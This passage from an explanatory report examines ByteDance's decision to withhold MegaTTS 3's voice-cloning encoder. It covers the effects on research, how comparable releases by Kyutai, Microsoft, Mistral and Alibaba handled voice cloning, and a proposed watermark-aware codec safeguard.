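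WaveVAE is even harder to test, because measuring how well it preserves speech requires both its encoder and its decoder. Outsiders could compare ByteDance's recordings with the audio decoded from the matching latent files, but they could not run the test on their own recordings. They therefore could not independently repeat the paper's comparison with EnCodec and DAC, or use new recordings to check the README's claim that WaveVAE restores speech "almost losslessly".

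The missing encoder also rules out some of the uses that Jiang and colleagues recommend. They suggest WaveVAE's latents as a training target for other speech models and as a basis for voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording. Both uses require developers to encode their own audio first, as does fine-tuning MegaTTS 3 on new speech. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc argued that withholding the encoder limited people's ability to study the model and contribute to it.

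Another option was to rebuild the system from the paper. Jiang and colleagues describe the architecture and training settings, and list the ten random seeds over which they averaged their automatic test results. The main model's training data, Libri-Light, is public, but the team transcribed it with an internal speech recogniser, so a rebuild would need different transcripts. Training would also be expensive, at three million steps in total on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors. A successful rebuild would test the paper's method, but not how well ByteDance's released weights perform.

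## How was the decision received, and did it limit voice cloning?

MegaTTS 3 drew plenty of interest even without its encoder. On 7 April 2025, sixteen days after the release, Jiang and colleagues' GitHub project had 4,024 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 249 forks, or copies of the code. SourcePulse counted 6,009 stars about seven months after the release, so about two thirds of them came in the first sixteen days.

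Reactions to the missing encoder are harder to find. They are mostly comments by users who wanted to run the software, with little press coverage. Bowen mentioned the discussion in a 13-minute YouTube review but spent most of it installing and testing the model. None of these reactions came from voice actors or others whose voices might be copied, though they had at least as much at stake.

### The complaints on Hugging Face

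After ByteDance referred yuanjv to the model card, another user in the thread quoted the security notice and guessed that ByteDance wanted to protect copyright or prevent misuse. This user seemed fairly content with what was available, calling the architecture informative and the model good, at least for Chinese.

ByteDance confirmed neither copyright nor misuse as its reason for withholding the encoder. These are different problems, because someone can own a recording, such as one of their own phone calls, and still use it to impersonate the other speaker. Misuse is the more likely reason, given the paper's ethics statement.

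In a separate thread, twpc politely asked for the full release and questioned whether a project with a missing component lives up to open-source principles. The user argued that publishing the encoder would make the system safer because the community could find and fix its vulnerabilities, that withholding it slows innovation that could benefit everyone, and that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. No reply from ByteDance appears in the thread.

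The argument that outside scrutiny improves safety works well for ordinary software flaws. If an outsider finds a bug that lets attackers take over a computer, the developers can fix it and protect everyone who installs the update. But an encoder that turns a stranger's voice into accurate latents is doing what its developers built it to do. More scrutiny would not remove the risk of misuse, and might well increase it by improving the encoder. ByteDance's phrase "security issues" made it easy to confuse this risk with a software flaw.

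A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. People who build detectors for fake speech need samples from many speakers, and an encoder would let them produce these without waiting for ByteDance. The point about lost research is also sound, because many tests and uses of WaveVAE require the encoder. But twpc does not estimate the risks or suggest a middle course, such as giving the encoder only to vetted researchers.

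### How long the restriction lasted

By September 2025, a third party's encoder had made voice cloning with MegaTTS 3 publicly available. ByteDance's decision to withhold its own encoder therefore limited cloning with this model for about half a year at most.

Withholding the encoder probably had little effect on voice cloning in general, even at first. People could already clone voices with F5-TTS when ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 in March 2025, and listeners in ByteDance's own test had rated the two models almost equal in how closely they matched the original speaker.

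There are no public figures on how many people tried to misuse MegaTTS 3, gave up, or moved to another model. The conclusion that withholding the encoder had little effect on voice cloning is based on the availability of alternatives rather than a count of cloned voices.

### Later models without cloning

Other developers have since made similar choices. In July 2025 the French research lab Kyutai released Kyutai TTS, an English and French model that takes its voice from a ten-second sample. Kyutai withheld the voice embedding model, which converts this sample into numbers, so that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. In its 3 July announcement, Kyutai said it did this to prevent abuse. Users instead get hundreds of ready-made voices, drawn from speech collections such as VCTK, and can donate their own voices anonymously.

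Kyutai TTS is missing only the step that captures a speaker's identity. It uses a separate audio codec, Mimi, and the public code can run both the encoder and the decoder. Outsiders can therefore compress and restore any recording and measure the loss, which they cannot do with ByteDance's official WaveVAE files.

Kyutai also explained on the model card why it did not rely on watermarks, hidden signals that identify audio as synthetic. It said that users of an open model can easily switch the watermark off, and that in its early experiments, passing audio through Mimi removed every watermark used by existing TTS systems.

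The first objection is hard to answer for any model that people run on their own computers. The second may depend on the codec and the watermark. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong passed speech through EnCodec, a detector for the AudioSeal watermark still classified 98.5% of clips correctly. Some developers already use watermarks. The open model Chatterbox, for example, comes with one switched on by default, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026).

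Microsoft restricted voice cloning only after people misused a more open release. According to the GitHub page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company published VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September, after discovering uses that went against the project's intent. For a smaller model released that December, Microsoft supplied voices only as precomputed embeddings, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes and partly to make speech start sooner. Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. This is close to ByteDance's arrangement, although nothing suggests that Microsoft copied it.

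Like ByteDance, the French AI company Mistral withheld the encoder needed for voice cloning when it released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. This codec encoder turns a reference clip into tokens, which the rest of the model uses to imitate the speaker. Mistral's download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, offers 20 preset voices and directs users who want "voice customization" to the company's AI Studio. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, trying to clone a voice with the download produces an error message because the encoder weights are missing.

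Mistral sells access to the complete model. Its announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), advertises custom voices from as little as three seconds of audio, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. The open version has a non-commercial licence, which Mistral attributes to the licence on the preset voices. The announcement gives no safety reason for leaving the encoder out of the open version.

A commercial motive would explain Mistral's choice of which files to release just as well as a safety motive. Keeping cloning on its own servers lets the company charge for it, refuse requests, and close abusers' accounts. ByteDance's motive looks a little clearer because the company gave a security reason and its instructions for the request queue mention no fee, but neither fact rules out a commercial interest.

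The missing encoder also limits how far outsiders can check Mistral's results. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that listeners in blind tests preferred the model to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival, 58.3% of the time with each system's default voices and 68.4% of the time with cloned voices. Because the public download lacks voice cloning, anyone repeating the cloning test has to use Mistral's service.

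### Models that clone voices out of the box

Two months before Voxtral TTS appeared, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS with no such restriction. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. Several of them can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The team published the models and the tokenizers, which do the job of WaveVAE, under the same Apache-2.0 licence as MegaTTS 3. The team reports that its clones resemble the original speakers more closely than those from the commercial services MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten languages, but it does not discuss misuse.

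The names of two MegaTTS 3 authors, Ziyue Jiang and Jialong Zuo, also appear among the contributors to Qwen3-TTS. If they are the same people, they have taken some of the expertise behind MegaTTS 3 to another company's model, which anyone can use for cloning, and withholding the encoder could not have prevented that.

Qwen3-TTS is easy to use. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, Willison described recording himself reading his website's "about" page, then using the model to generate a reading of its own announcement in his voice. He warned that anyone with a graphics card and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, could now clone a voice.

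Soon, voice cloning did not even require a graphics card. Kyutai's Pocket TTS, also from January 2026, has 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop processor. According to its official documentation, *Pocket TTS*, the model generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air. It accepts an ordinary recording as the reference clip and has a command to save the voice as a small file for later use. ByteDance's request queue provided much the same service, but requests went through a safety check and users had to wait.

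Six months earlier, Kyutai had withheld the ability to clone voices. On a single page, *Text-to-speech*, Kyutai invites users to clone any voice with Pocket TTS and to donate their voices for the older model. The documentation does not explain the change. Kyutai may have decided that withholding the ability no longer achieved much, or that a small model posed less risk.

Kyutai now relies on terms of use. To get the model, people must log in and accept terms that forbid cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent. Honest users can learn from these terms what they may do, but Kyutai cannot see how people use the model on their own computers. Its documentation even lists a community project that lets players talk to characters from the game *Hogwarts Legacy* in their original voices, but does not mention whether the actors agreed.

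The number of voice-cloning models keeps growing. *FireRedTTS3*, for example, offers cloning in 24 languages. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS, Chatterbox, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2 on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model. If that holds more widely, a would-be impersonator who loses access to one model can use another that works about as well.

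### Is withholding still worthwhile?

The best argument for withholding is that a developer can reverse it. A developer who is unsure how people will use a model can hold back the riskiest part, watch what happens and decide later. ByteDance could have published the encoder at any time, as Kyutai in effect did when it released a model with cloning. Microsoft could not fully undo its release of VibeVoice-TTS, because people had eleven days to download the code before it was removed from GitHub, and they still had their copies afterward.

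Even a delay of half a year can be useful, because it gives banks some time to stop relying on voices as proof of identity and gives families time to learn that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake. F5-TTS and similar models were already available, which reduced this benefit.

ByteDance's restriction could discourage casual misuse even after September 2025, because not everyone who might misuse a voice model is determined or skilled. A person who wants to humiliate a classmate may try a cloning button in a web demo but never look for an unofficial component. The restriction would not deter people who used another model's demo instead.

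Withholding voice cloning can also signal what is expected of responsible developers. If most of them withheld it, impersonators would have fewer good tools, and each decision to withhold it would have a larger effect. So far, Kyutai and Microsoft have restricted cloning in some of their models, while Qwen3-TTS and Pocket TTS make it available to anyone who downloads them.

The first argument against withholding the encoder is that it hinders researchers who want to study MegaTTS 3 more than impersonators, who can switch to another model. Legitimate users also lose the privacy of working on their own computers. eWeek's *Meet Pocket TTS* gives the example of someone with ALS, a disease that can take away the ability to speak, who records their voice on a laptop while they still can and keeps the file to themselves. With MegaTTS 3, the same person would have had to upload the recording to a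 shared folder and hope that ByteDance approved it.

Withholding part of a model seems most useful when the model can do something that no public model can, and when the developer uses the time gained to prepare a safer release. MegaTTS 3 had no such unique capability, and there is no public sign that ByteDance used the time to prepare a safer release. The decision may still have been reasonable in March 2025, when ByteDance could not know how quickly an unofficial encoder would appear. But it hindered outside researchers considerably and probably prevented little cloning.

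Withholding the voice-cloning encoder does not stop people from using a model in other ways. Hugging Face has recorded about 151,000 downloads of Kyutai TTS in a month and 87,000 of Voxtral TTS, so preset voices appear to be enough for many purposes.

### Encoders that reject protected recordings

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different safeguard at Interspeech, a speech technology conference, in August 2025. Developers would publish the encoder but train it to treat recordings with an inaudible watermark as silence. Speakers who do not want to be cloned would add the watermark to their recordings before posting them online.

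To build this behaviour in, the team trained a codec on equal numbers of clean and watermarked clips. For an input x, the sound that the codec should restore, x̂, is:

- x̂ = x if the clip has no watermark
- x̂ = 0, or complete silence, if it has one

The team then trained a TTS model on the codec's output. When someone supplies a watermarked reference clip, the encoder passes on little of the voice, so the model has little to imitate. A separate watermark detector would be simpler, but users could delete it from open code. This protection is built into the encoder's weights, and replacing the encoder with an ordinary one would mean retraining the TTS model, which the team expects to be expensive.

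The team tested the idea with EnCodec and an open version of the TTS model VALL-E:

| Codec | Reference clip | WER | Speaker similarity | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 14.1% | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| Ordinary | Watermarked | 13.9% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Watermark-aware | Clean | 15.0% | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Watermark-aware | Watermarked | 51.0% | 0.74 | 1.27 |

The new codec reduces quality only slightly with clean clips but makes speech from watermarked clips close to useless, although the similarity score shows that some of the voice is still copied. Training the TTS model to refuse watermarked clips, with the codec unchanged, barely worked, lowering the listener rating only from 3.52 to 3.21.

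An impersonator might try to damage the watermark first, so the team also trained the codec on clips edited with filters, echo, MP3 compression and other changes. This made it much more robust, but when the team lowered the clips' volume, the codec's accuracy in telling watermarked from clean recordings still fell to 53.5%, barely better than guessing. The word error rate for watermarked clips was only 31.9%.

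This approach could have let ByteDance give researchers a MegaTTS 3 encoder to test while keeping some protection for speakers. But ByteDance would have had to retrain both WaveVAE and the transformer, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on continuous latents like WaveVAE's. It would also protect only people who had already marked their recordings with a watermark the encoder had learned to recognise, so it would not cover unmarked recordings such as a politician's old speeches or a voicemail message.
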